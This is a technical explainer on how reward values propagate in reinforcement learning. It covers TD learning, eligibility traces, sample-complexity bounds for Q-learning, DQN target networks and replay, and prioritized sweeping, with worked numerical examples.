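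Random routes slow the reward down, but whether the delay becomes exponential depends on how many states the routes pass through. Suppose each cell is replaced by m interchangeable ones, and the agent enters one of them at random at each step. Each cell is then updated in one episode out of m on average, and the average estimate follows the corridor formula with α/m in place of α. Ten alternatives at each distance raise the time for cell 99 from about 1,000 episodes to about 10,000, but the time still grows in proportion to the distance.

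Now suppose the routes never rejoin. The agent begins in a single state, each of its first 19 moves leads at random to one of two new states, and the twentieth ends the episode with a reward of 1. Over half a million states lie one step before the reward, and the agent has to return to one of them before TD(0) can pass any value back from it. At α = 0.1, the starting state takes roughly ten million episodes to reach half its value, compared with 197 in a corridor of the same length. With a Monte Carlo target it takes 7 episodes in either case, because every episode ends in the same reward and updates the starting state directly. In this branching environment, the exponential claim also holds for a constant step size, provided the agent learns each state's value independently.

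The second half of the theorem concerns eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states. With traces, a single TD error corrects many earlier estimates at once, and the correction shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back. The parameter λ runs from 0, which gives TD(0), to 1, which gives Monte Carlo targets. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that for λ below 1 this correction also fades exponentially with distance, but again the total time doesn't grow exponentially with the corridor's length. Each "heads" now moves the reward back by a random number of cells that averages 1/(1−λ). At λ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the reward travels about one cell per episode instead of a tenth of one, and cell 99 reaches half its value after about 100 episodes.

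*RUDDER* addresses slow propagation by moving the reward itself. A separate network learns to predict an episode's total return from the states and actions so far, and each step receives a reward equal to the change in that prediction, so an action that makes success more likely is rewarded immediately. If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward is zero everywhere, and learning an action's value only requires averaging its immediate reward. An imperfect redistribution still leaves the best policies unchanged, but values must propagate back through some of the steps as before. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, the method learned far faster than TD with eligibility traces.

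*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young et al., 2024) lets λ vary along the path, setting it at each step to the probability that a learned model assigned to the next state. In a corridor with an accurate model, this probability is always 1, so the first episode affects all the cells, as it would with Monte Carlo targets. Where the next state is hard to predict, λ falls and the method bootstraps more. A poor model slows propagation, at worst to the speed of TD(0).

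### The moving TD error

The reward's progress is visible in the TD errors. In episode n, the TD error at cell k is

γ^k × P(exactly k heads in n−1 tosses)

In the first episode the whole error is at cell 0, where the reward arrives unpredicted. In later episodes the error forms a bump that moves back by about α cells per episode, widening and flattening. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the bump in episode 501 is centred on cell 50, and its peak is 6% of the reward. Jensen plots the same movement for a simulated agent on the cliff grid.

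Neuroscientists have looked for this bump in the brain because the activity of dopamine neurons in trained animals resembles a TD error. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, gave seven untrained mice a one-second odour, followed two seconds later by a drop of water. Early in training, dopamine in the ventral striatum rose late in the interval. The peak then moved towards the odour in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. Earlier experiments had missed the shift, and the group attributes its own earlier failure partly to a slow sensor and a shorter delay. The published version, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, reports the shift in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine. But Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning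 to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, cite two other studies that found no moving bump. They add that TD learning with long eligibility traces predicts little or no shift, so its absence would not rule out TD learning in general. A simulated Monte Carlo learner in the 2020 study produced no such shift, so the mouse recordings favour step-by-step bootstrapping in that task, although they don't establish that the brain always learns this way.

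## How many samples a longer horizon costs

Every move in the corridor has a single outcome, so the learner has no noise to average out. Most problems have random outcomes, and a learner must then see the same transition many times before its estimates settle. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. The guarantee must hold for every finite problem of a given size, so it accounts for both the slow backward movement of rewards and the noise. Below, H is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

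### What the guarantees count

A sample is one observed transition from a state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds H. An estimate is ε-accurate when its error is at most ε for every state-action pair.

In synchronous learning, a simulator supplies a fresh next state for every state-action pair at each iteration, and the learner updates all the pairs together, so each iteration is a noisy sweep. In asynchronous learning, the agent follows a single path and updates only the pair it has just visited. Most of the theory starts with the synchronous case because it removes the problem of reaching rare states.

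For step sizes of 1/n, Even-Dar and Mansour's bound is exponential in H, on the order of 2^H · H⁴/ε² samples per state-action pair. Their polynomial bound, for step sizes of 1/n^ω, grows most slowly with H at ω = 0.8. Wainwright, in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019), analysed step sizes of 1/(1+(1−γ)n), which reduce the order to H⁵/ε². At γ = 0.99 this is the schedule 100/(100+n), which slows propagation in the corridor mostly at distances too heavily discounted to matter. Value takes about 10,000 episodes to reach 459 steps back, the 1% cutoff used earlier.

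Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, lowered the power of H to four and proved that plain Q-learning cannot do better in the worst case. They also showed that TD learning, which evaluates a fixed policy and so takes no maximum over actions, needs only the third power. This matches the minimax lower bound, the number of samples that even the best possible method needs on the hardest problem. The minimax order for learning optimal action values is also H³/ε² per state-action pair, so worst-case Q-learning needs more samples than the best possible method by a factor of order H.

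| Method | Step size | Samples per state-action pair | Increase from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 at fixed ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Even-Dar and Mansour) | 1/n | 2^H · H⁴/ε² | about 10³¹ times |
| Q-learning (Even-Dar and Mansour) | 1/n^0.8 | H⁵/ε^2.5 | 100,000 times |
| Q-learning (Wainwright) | 1/(1+(1−γ)n) | H⁵/ε² | 100,000 times |
| Q-learning (Li and colleagues) | constant, or as in the row above | H⁴/ε² | 10,000 times |
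| TD learning (Li and colleagues) | constant, or as in the row above | H³/ε² | 1,000 times |
| Best possible method | any | H³/ε² | 1,000 times |

The orders omit constants and logarithms, so they can be used to compare two horizons but not to predict the length of a run. For example, the condition in Li and colleagues' theorem for Q-learning includes the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of iterations, which is about 36,000 for a million iterations.

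### Where the powers of the horizon come from

Suppose a learner runs T synchronous iterations with a constant step size α. Each iteration shrinks the initial error by a factor of about 1 − α(1−γ). For that error to become negligible by the end, α must be at least of order H/T, ignoring logarithms. An estimate with step size α averages roughly its last 1/α targets, so it uses only about T/H samples.

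The next state's value can lie anywhere between 0 and H, so the standard deviation of a single target can be of order H. Averaging T/H targets reduces this to H√(H/T). Bootstrapping then passes the error in one state back to the states before it, and the errors from successive steps can add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = H times the error from a single step. The total is √(H⁵/T), which falls to ε when T is of order H⁵/ε². Chen and colleagues present a version of this argument before their sharper one.

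A sharper bound follows because the noise cannot be at its largest at every step. The whole return lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². This variance is a discounted sum of contributions from about H steps, so the average variance per step is at most of order H instead of H², which corresponds to a standard deviation of order √H instead of H. The error bound drops to √(H⁴/T), so the number of samples needed for a given error grows as the fourth power of H.

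The linearity of TD learning's updates reduces the number of samples needed by a further factor of the horizon H. Positive and negative errors continue to cancel as they move back through the states, so the final estimate averages the noise over all T iterations rather than only the last T/H.

The maximum in Q-learning prevents this cancellation. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to belong to an action whose recent samples were lucky, so the maximum is too high on average even if each estimate is correct on average. Bootstrapping accumulates this over-estimation because the error always has the same sign. Chen and colleagues point out that under-estimates in Q-learning still follow TD learning's third-power order, so the extra factor of H comes from over-estimates alone.

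### A problem with four states

Li and colleagues proved their lower bound with a four-state problem. States 0 and 3 are absorbing, with rewards of 0 and 1 per step. State 2 has one action, which gives a reward of 1 and then stays in state 2 with probability p or moves to state 0 with probability 1−p. State 1 works the same way but has two identical actions. They set p to (4γ−1)/(3γ), which makes the true value of states 1 and 2 exactly three quarters of H. At γ = 0.99, p is about 0.9966 and the value is 75.

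State 2 alone illustrates why the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as H³. Any method has to estimate p from samples, and a small error in p changes the value by about 0.56H² times that error. After N samples, the typical error in the value is about 0.32 × H^1.5/√N. Knowing the value to within 1 takes about 90 samples at γ = 0.9 and about 104,000 at γ = 0.99.

State 1 adds over-estimation because its target uses the larger of two action estimates. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.001, an approximate calculation shows state 2's estimate settling around 75 and fluctuating by about 0.8. The two action estimates in state 1 typically differ by about 0.14, so the larger exceeds their average by about 0.06. This excess enters the target at every update, and bootstrapping multiplies it by 75, so the value of state 1 settles near 79. The over-estimate is about five times the ordinary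 noise. A step size of 0.0001 reduces the over-estimate to about 1.3, but raises the number of iterations needed to bring the starting error down to 1% from about 345,000 to 3.45 million.

The proof shows that no constant step size avoids the problem. If the step size is below about 4H/T, state 2's estimate, which starts at zero, does not have time to rise to its true value. If it is above about H²/T, state 2's estimate is too noisy. In between, state 1's estimate is too high. This over-estimate could cancel the remaining initial shortfall, but state 3 has the same kind of shortfall and no noise to offset it. Some state therefore always ends with a mean squared error of order at least H⁴/T, up to logarithmic factors.

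### Fixed accuracy and proportional accuracy

The increases in the table assume that ε stays the same as the horizon grows, although the largest possible value rises from 10 to 100. If ε grows in proportion to H, two powers of H cancel. TD learning then needs about 10 times as many samples and Q-learning about 100 times as many.

This calculation depends on the bounds holding for large ε. Li and colleagues' main theorems covered only ε up to 1, which means 1% accuracy at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues extended bounds of the same order to every ε up to H, so the factors of 10 and 100 also apply to coarse estimates.

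Whether accuracy should be measured as a fixed ε or as a proportion of H depends on what the value function has to detect. A steady stream of rewards contributes an amount that grows with H, so proportional accuracy is enough to detect it. The contribution of a single reward or penalty does not grow with H. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds 0.37 to the true value, and an error of 1% of H, which is 1, would hide it. The fixed-ε figures therefore apply to isolated distant events, and the number of samples needed grows much faster with the horizon. A very large penalty is an exception, provided that the agent's experience includes it.

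### Closing the gap

Variance reduction is one way to recover the missing factor of H. It divides training into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average targets under a fixed reference set of values. During the epoch, it uses fresh samples only to correct for the difference between the current values and the reference. As the reference improves, this difference shrinks, and so does the noise. According to Li and colleagues, Wainwright proved that Q-learning with variance reduction reaches the minimax order for ε below 1.

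Model-based methods avoid the problem differently, by counting how often each action leads to each next state, estimating the transition probabilities from those counts, and computing values as if the estimates were exact. In the four-state problem with 345,000 samples of each action, a model-based learner would overestimate state 1 by only about 0.3, compared with about 4 for Q-learning with a step size of 0.001. It still favors the action whose samples happened to turn out better, but it uses all the samples and not just the recent ones. These methods reach the minimax order for every ε up to H, and Chen and colleagues report that no known model-free method does so when ε is much larger than 1. They need more memory, however, because a table of transition probabilities has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state.

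Double Q-learning, a popular remedy for overestimation, keeps two sets of value estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to evaluate it. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had proved it needs fewer samples than standard Q-learning.

### When the total reward cannot grow

The proportional calculation suggests that longer horizons require more samples largely because the values are larger. To remove this effect, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) proposed comparing short and long tasks with the total reward per episode capped at the same amount. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would still grow as a power of the episode length L. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2020 with a method whose episode count grows only as a power of log L. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) then gave a method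 whose episode count does not depend on L, provided rewards are non-negative and total at most 1 per episode.

Each episode still contains L steps, so the number of individual samples grows in proportion to L. The cap on total reward allows all of the reward to arrive in a single step, which makes the problem harder than under the more common assumption that the reward at each step is at most 1/L. Methods designed for that easier case usually need more samples, by some power of L, when only the total is capped.

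The number of episodes in this result grows steeply with the number of states. For S states and A actions, it is of order (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, ten states and two actions would give a factor of 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. With a simulator that can start from any state, the requirement falls to the order of S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of L samples.

The independence from L also assumes that the number of states stays fixed as episodes get longer. A long episode among a few states revisits them many times, which gives more data about each, but a longer corridor has more cells, each visited once per episode, so the bound grows with its length. The method is also not one-step TD learning. The result shows that a long horizon does not by itself make a problem statistically hard, not that one-step backups propagate value any faster.

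### Worst cases and ordinary problems

With no randomness, a step size of 1 makes each synchronous iteration an exact sweep, and 917 sweeps are enough for an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With noise, state 2 of the four-state problem needs about a billion samples for the same accuracy. State 2 is hard because every step carries a small chance, matched to the length of the horizon, of losing all future reward. This structure appears in tasks where one unlucky event ends a long run of success, but not in tasks that allow quick recovery from mistakes.

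The extra factor of H for Q-learning also arises only when actions have nearly equal values. If the second action in state 1 gave a reward 0.5 lower than the first, the maximum would almost always select the first action at a step size of 0.001, and the over-estimate would nearly vanish. Real problems often contain many near-ties, because one small action among hundreds seldom changes the outcome much. Over-estimation is therefore a practical concern, though the fourth power is a worst-case limit. Li and colleagues mention research that bounds the error of TD learning with averaged iterates using properties of the particular problem. Such bounds would be more useful for judging a given run.

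In one respect the synchronous bounds are too optimistic. For asynchronous Q-learning, Li and colleagues proved a bound of order

H⁴/(μ ε²) + H · t_mix/μ

where μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on the least-visited state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. When all pairs are equally common, 1/μ is simply the number of pairs. But suppose an agent picks at random between two actions, and every wrong choice sends it back to the start. The state it reaches after 20 correct choices in a row takes up about one step in two million, and each further choice halves that share. The bound is polynomial in H, yet the number of samples grows exponentially with the distance to the reward, because μ shrinks exponentially.

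## Counting value backups when a target network and replay are used

Deep Q-learning stores its value estimates in a neural network instead of a table. DeepMind's 2015 version, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and played at about the level of a professional games tester. To keep training stable, DQN added replay, which reuses stored transitions for further updates, and a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the targets. Replay can speed up the backward movement of value, but the target network limits how fast it can go.

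### The training loop

At each step the agent picks an action, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It stores the transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Every few steps it draws a random minibatch of stored transitions, often 32, and computes a target for each:

r + γ max Q⁻(s′,a′)

Q⁻ is the target network. A gradient step moves the current network's estimates slightly towards these targets. Every C steps, the program overwrites Q⁻ with the current network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the target network and experience replay both improve performance dramatically.

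Between two copies to the target network, the targets depend only on observed rewards and a fixed network, Q⁻, so the learner is solving an ordinary regression problem. The exact solution is one backup of Q⁻ for every state-action pair, which is one sweep of value iteration. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) therefore writes the result of K such periods as K approximate backups applied in turn to the starting estimate.

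The period between target-network updates is most like a sweep if the data also stay fixed, and they nearly do. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the replay memory changes very little between updates. With a memory of a million transitions and an update every 10,000 steps, new transitions replace 1% of the memory between updates.

### At most one step per copy

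In the corridor example, the table starts at zero and the target table Q⁻ starts as a copy of it. During the first period, only cell 0 has a nonzero target. Replaying the step out of cell 1 ten thousand times would still leave that step's target at zero. Cell 1's estimate can change only after the first copy puts cell 0's estimate into Q⁻. After M copies, cell M is the furthest cell whose estimate can have changed, however much data or compute is used in each period.

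The learner attains that ceiling only if it fits its targets closely in each period. If it updates every cell m times per period with step size α, each estimate moves a fraction p = 1 − (1−α)^m of the way to its frozen target. The earlier coin formula then holds with periods in place of episodes and p in place of α. With m = 1 this is TD(0). The table gives the reach after 1,000 updates of every cell at α = 0.1.

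| Updates per cell between copies | Periods | Share of the gap closed per period | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 99 |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 64 |
| 50 | 20 | 99.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.997% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | nearly 100% | 0 |

A short target-network period moves value faster because the learner makes fewer updates toward targets that its estimates have already nearly reached. In the corridor, the extra updates from a longer period are wasted, but when rewards are random they average out noise, which is the main argument for longer periods.

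### The count for the 2015 Atari agent

DQN used γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. It trained for 50 million frames on each game and had a target-network copying interval of 10,000, but both numbers are ambiguous without their units.

The agent repeated each action for four game frames, so "frames" could mean game frames or agent steps. Training covered about 38 days of play, or about 197 million game frames at 60 frames a second. The 50 million frames must therefore be agent steps.

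The interval between copies is harder to settle because the sources use different units. The agent's published hyperparameter table gives it in parameter updates, and the agent made one update every four steps, which implies a copy every 40,000 steps. But *DQN 3.0*, the code DeepMind released for reproducing the results, counts agent steps. Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement-learning library that takes most of its DQN defaults from the same agent, also counts agent steps.

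| Unit of the interval | Agent steps per copy | Copies in the run | Copies per effective horizon | Transitions drawn per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 80,000 |
| Parameter updates | 40,000 | 1,250 | 12.5 | 320,000 |

Both counts are well above 459, the number of steps at which a reward's weight falls to 1%. Over the full run, the discount factor therefore limited how far ahead the agent could look more than the number of copies did. Early in training, the number of copies was the tighter limit. After a million steps the agent had made about 100 copies on the first reading and 25 on the second. With 25 copies, a reward 100 steps away would have no effect on the values in a table, although discounting should leave it 37% of its value. The count passes 459 after about 4.6 million steps on the first reading and 18.4 million on the second, more than a third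 of the way through the run.

A table would also fall far short of this ceiling, because each period draws only a small part of the memory. Any one of a million transitions has about an 8% chance of being drawn in a period with 80,000 draws, and about 27% in a period with 320,000. Suppose a table had a separate entry for each of the million transitions, all lying along one path, and the memory never changed. Even with a step size of 1, the reach at the end of the run would be only about 380 on the first reading and 340 on the second. At a step size of 0.1, it would be about 40 on both. The two readings nearly agree because the main limit is now the number of updates per entry, which doesn't depend on the interval. These figures don't limit DQN, because its network carries each update over to similar screens.

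### Slowly averaged targets

Many later agents move the target network a little after every update instead of replacing it at intervals:

Q⁻ ← τQ + (1−τ)Q⁻

Estimates from j updates ago have a weight of τ(1−τ)^j, so their average age is about 1/τ updates. With the common choice of τ = 0.005, the average age is about 200 updates.

If the learner updates every corridor cell each time, an estimate takes about 1/α updates to follow its target, and the averaged copy takes about another 1/τ to follow the estimate. Value therefore moves back one cell every 1/α + 1/τ updates. With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.005, this lag is about 210 updates per cell, so value reaches roughly 4,800 cells after a million updates. A little value travels faster than this. Cell 2 already changes at the third update, but only by one forty-millionth of its true value, so the lag still determines the reach in practice.

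Copying every 2,500 updates, which is DQN's interval if one counts agent steps, moves value about as fast as τ = 0.0004. Using τ = 0.005 instead moves value roughly twelve times as fast.

The two mechanisms can also be combined by accident. Stable-Baselines3 has separate settings for τ and the interval between target updates. By default, τ is 1, which gives a complete copy, and the interval is 10,000 environment steps. Someone who lowers τ to 0.005 but leaves the interval at its default gets a lag of about two million steps. In a 50-million-step run, a table would then have a reach of about 25.

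### How long a period should be

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse Q-learning with frozen targets as two nested loops. The outer loop performs value iteration, with one approximate backup per target update. The inner loop computes that backup by stochastic gradient descent, which in the tabular case is a series of Q-learning updates towards the frozen targets. Because samples are limited, running more backups leaves fewer samples to make each one accurate.

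Let E_n be the largest value error after n copies, and η_n the expected error of the next inner loop compared with an exact backup. The new estimate is off by η_n on average from the exact backup, and the exact backup is at most γE_n from the true values, by the contraction argument for value iteration. Adding the two gives

E[E_{n+1}] ≤ γE_n + η_n

The recursion holds for any optimiser inside the loop. If every period has the same inner error η, bootstrapping can again multiply it by the effective horizon, so the upper bound on the error never falls below η/(1−γ).

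To bound η_n, Weissmann and colleagues assume that each update selects every state-action pair with probability at least ξ. They restart the step size at 1 after each copy and reduce it as 1/(1 + ξk/2) at the kth update. A period of K_n updates then has

η_n ≤ (√c₁ · E_n + √c₂) / √K_n

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of pairs, ξ, γ and, for c₂, the noise in the rewards. Halving the inner error takes about four times as many updates. Early in training E_n is large and even a rough backup brings the estimates closer to the truth, so short periods are efficient. Near the true values, the inner error dominates and further progress requires longer periods.

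For bounded rewards and an effective horizon H, the best fixed period needs samples of order

H⁵ log(H/ε) / (ξ²ε²)

when γ is near 1. Letting each period be longer than the last by a factor of about γ^(−2/3) removes the logarithm, leaving H⁵/(ξ²ε²). (The full theorem uses (1+γ)/2 in place of γ, so its periods grow about half as fast.) The proof that no fixed period can do better, in its order of growth, applies to their error bound and not directly to the algorithm. Both orders are also higher than the H⁴/(με²) that Li and colleagues proved for ordinary asynchronous Q-learning once the sample count is large, where μ plays a role similar to ξ. The theory therefore compares ways of freezing targets, without showing that freezing them saves samples in a table.

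Lengthening the period between copies during training also reduces the number of copies. At γ = 0.99, the period grows by 0.67% per copy, so it doubles about every 103 copies. Starting from a period of 10,000 steps, a run of 50 million steps would make about 530 copies, compared with 5,000 with a fixed period. Starting from 40,000, it would make about 335 instead of 1,250, fewer than the 459 needed to cover rewards whose discounted weight is at least 1%. Because the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, a designer who wants both accuracy and propagation over many steps has to start with a short period.

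#### The GridWorld and Lunar Lander runs

The first experiment used a four-by-four grid with 52 state-action pairs. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward averaging 1 on leaving the opposite corner. Ordinary steps give an average reward of −0.015, and three "bomb" squares give −3. The task is difficult because some squares give either −2.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. Their average is slightly worse than an ordinary step, but a few lucky draws make them look better. The learner sampled all 52 pairs uniformly, and the experiment used 50 random seeds for each setting.

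With γ = 0.9, periods of 1,000 and 10,000 updates reduced the error at first but then left it comparatively high. Only a period of 100,000 brought it down to around 0.1. With γ = 0.95, a period of 1,000 failed throughout. The error kept falling when the period started at 10,000 or 100,000 and grew, but could remain substantial when the period grew from 1,000. With γ = 0.7, all the growing schedules reached a low error.

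The plateaus come from sampling error. A period of 1,000 updates gives each pair about 19 samples. In the noisy squares a single reward has a standard deviation of 2.05, so even a plain average of 19 is typically off by 0.47. The maximum in the target then selects the estimates that are too high, as in the four-state problem, and the next period starts from them. With 100,000 updates per period, the typical error is only 0.05.

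However, the comparison changes the step size as well as the copy period. The step size restarts at 1 after every copy, so it falls only to about 0.09 in a period of 1,000 updates but to about 0.001 in a period of 100,000. Ordinary Q-learning, with a period of 1, ran at a large constant step size, and Weissmann and colleagues attribute its failure to the over-estimation this caused early on. Smaller steps would have reduced that over-estimation without any frozen targets. The experiment also tests noise more than distance, because the goal's reward has to pass back through only six earlier states to reach the start.

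The idea was also tested with a neural network on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Again, training with short periods sometimes failed completely. With medium periods the agent learned quickly and then stalled, and with long ones it learned slowly but successfully. Increasing the period during training made learning steadier, which helped runs that began with a short period and did not harm those that began with a long one. To match the theory, the experiments used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, DQN's usual optimiser, and lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 within each period. It is therefore still unknown whether agents trained with Adam would benefit.

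They also tried copying whenever the current backup was accurate enough, instead of after a set number of updates. The program tracks the average TD error for each pair, so that positive and negative noise cancels, and copies when the typical size of these averages falls below 1/n² in the nth period. On the grid this converged better than copying every million updates, but that baseline was easy to beat because its period was ten times the longest in the main experiment.

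### What replay adds and what it cannot

The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step, which is one quarter for DQN. Each update uses 32 transitions, so DQN draws eight stored transitions for every new one and replays each transition about eight times on average before discarding it.

More replay makes better use of rare transitions, such as the only step so far that led to a reward. Suppose an agent has walked the corridor 100 times. At α = 0.1, one update per cell per episode gives a reach of 9. If the agent instead replays each episode ten times and copies the table after every pass, the reach is 99.

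With one copy of the target network per episode, ten replays give a reach of 64. Unlimited replays give 99, one cell per period, and only more copies can raise it further. The order of the replayed transitions does not affect this limit, although it matters a great deal without a frozen copy.

Raising the replay ratio produces more target-network copies only if the program measures the copying interval in parameter updates, in which case four times as many updates produce four times as many copies. If it measures the interval in environment steps, as Stable-Baselines3 does, the number of copies stays the same and the extra updates only fit the network more closely to the targets in each period.

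Replay also cannot supply information missing from the memory. If ten stored attempts at an action happened to go well, replaying them a thousand times brings the estimate closer to that lucky average. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a convergence result for DQN that assumes the network can represent the true values exactly. In that result, the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions in the memory, so halving the error takes four times as many stored transitions.

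### Getting more than one step from each copy

An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps, so each copy to the target network can carry value back n steps. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on mountain car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley and every step gives a reward of −1. They ran each setting 100 times, training a DQN-style agent for 500 episodes per run, and by default updated the target network every 1,000 steps.

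Over the first 50 episodes, one-step Q-learning averaged 1,155 steps per episode and the 20-step version averaged 305. Over all 500 episodes, the averages were 351 and 154. One reason may be how far back value could move between target-network copies. The one-step agent had made about 57 copies by episode 50, so in a table value could have moved back at most 57 steps. The 20-step agent had made only 15 copies, but its limit was 319 steps because value could move back 20 steps per period. A trained car needs about 130 steps to escape. Faster backward movement may not account for the whole gain, because longer targets also add noise and depend more on actions chosen by an older policy.

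Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton then varied the copying interval for six 20-step methods. All six performed worse over the whole of training with an interval of 2,000 steps than with one of 500.

| 20-step method | Steps per episode, copy every 500 | Steps per episode, copy every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 152 | 161 |
| Sarsa | 159 | 167 |
| Retrace | 193 | 311 |
| Tree Backup | 194 | 339 |

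The table shows four of the six. Performance dropped most for Retrace and Tree Backup, probably because they use the target network at every step along the 20-step path, while Q-learning and Sarsa use it only at the end. The study did not test intervals below 500, so it did not find the point at which faster copying becomes harmful.

Iterated Q-networks keep one-step targets but learn several backups at once by training a chain of value functions. The first fits a backup of a frozen estimate, the second fits a backup of the first, and so on. In a table, a chain of five can carry a reward five steps beyond the frozen estimate before that estimate changes. Each function can learn only from what the previous one has already learned, so the chain cannot propagate value faster than Q-learning that uses no frozen targets. It reduces the time wasted during long periods between target updates, but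 requires training more outputs.

Target-free methods compute targets from the current network. In the corridor table above, this gives a reach of 99, compared with 9 when the current network is copied to a target network every 100 updates. Without a target network, the designer has to prevent runaway estimates in another way, such as normalising the signals inside the network.

### When copying keeps training stable

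A designer can safely shorten the period between target-network copies only if the target network is not what keeps the estimates from diverging. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) showed that, when evaluating a fixed policy, periodic copying does not improve long-run stability if step sizes shrink towards zero. If step sizes stay large, as they usually do in practice, copying can produce convergence where ordinary TD diverges, provided the designer tunes the period and, in some cases, adds a penalty on large weights.

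Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives exact conditions for the convergence of Q-learning when each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. A period of m = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, and as m grows without limit, each backup is fitted completely. The conditions use the joint spectral radius in these two cases, which is the fastest long-run rate at which errors can multiply when the best actions may change from one update to the next. If this rate is below 1 for complete fits and the step size is in a suitable range, Q-learning converges to the exact solution of the fitted Bellman equation for every sufficiently long period and every sufficiently small τ. If the rate is below 1 for ordinary Q-learning, then ordinary Q-learning converges. Neither condition implies the other, and together they do not determine whether Q-learning converges at intermediate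 periods.

A two-state example shows that longer periods between target-network copies can cause divergence. State A leads to state B, which ends the episode, and there are no rewards. The value estimates share a single weight w, with w for A and −3w for B, so the correct weight is 0. Let γ = 0.9 and let 90% of the updates come from A. Fitting the frozen targets completely multiplies w by −1.35, so the error grows by 35% with every copy. Without a frozen copy and at a step size of 0.1, an average update multiplies w by 0.58, so the error quickly shrinks toward 0. At that step size, training converges with up to nine updates between copies and diverges with ten or more.

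## Choosing the order of updates

With a frozen target network, a reward's value can move back at most one cell each time the network is copied, whatever order the learner uses for its updates. Without a frozen copy, the order can make a large difference. To measure that difference, we can extend the corridor to 100 cells, start every estimate at zero, and have each backup fully replace the old estimate.

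### Three ways through 100 cells

Going backward, the learner updates the cells in order from cell 0 to cell 99. Each target uses a neighbour's estimate that is already correct, so 100 backups make every estimate exact.

A forward sweep runs from cell 99 to cell 0. It updates each cell before the neighbour nearer the exit, so each sweep corrects only one more cell. Cell 99 becomes correct at the first backup of the 100th sweep, which is backup number 99 × 100 + 1 = 9,901.

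At any moment, a backup can correct only one cell, the one closest to the goal whose estimate is still wrong. A learner that picks cells at random hits that cell once in 100 tries on average, so correcting all 100 cells takes about 10,000 backups, give or take about 1,000. For a corridor of N cells, the backward order needs N backups and the other two orders need about N².

Most of this advantage disappears when the step size is small. In the earlier coin argument, heads moved the reward back one cell. In a backward pass, heads also allows another toss in the same pass, and tails ends it. A backward pass therefore moves the reward α/(1−α) cells on average, compared with α for a forward sweep, so the backward order is faster by a factor of 1/(1−α). This factor is 10 at α = 0.9, 2 at α = 0.5 and only 1.11 at α = 0.1.

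| Order | Backups to correct all cells, α = 1 | Backups until cell 99 reaches half its value, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 100 | 89,800 |
| Forward sweeps | 9,901 | about 99,600 |
| Random | about 10,000 | about 99,700 |

A learner that needs small steps to average out noise gains little from reversing the order of updates alone. One solution is to learn a model of the environment, because a backup that averages over the model's predictions has no sampling noise and can use a step size of 1.

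### Prioritized sweeping

In a corridor the best order is obvious, but in most problems the learner has to find it. Prioritized sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson introduced in 1993, works backward from whichever estimate has just changed. The learner keeps a model of transition probabilities and rewards, estimated from counts. It also keeps a list of each state's predecessors, the states from which some action can lead to it. A priority queue holds the states waiting for a backup. After each real step, the learner updates the model, adds the state it has just left to the queue, and repeats the following cycle a fixed number of times or until the queue is empty.

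1. Take the state with the highest priority off the queue.
2. Give it a full backup and record the size of the change, Δ.
3. For each predecessor that reaches this state with probability p, raise its priority to pΔ, unless its priority is already higher or pΔ is below a small threshold.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent has just discovered that leaving state A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. State B always leads to A. State C leads to A with probability 0.25 and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. State D has two actions, one leading to B and the other to C.

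| Backup | State | New value | Change | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | B (1), C (0.25) |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | D (0.9), C (0.25) |
| 3 | D | 0.81 | 0.81 | C (0.25) |
| 4 | C | 0.225 | 0.225 | D (0.225) |
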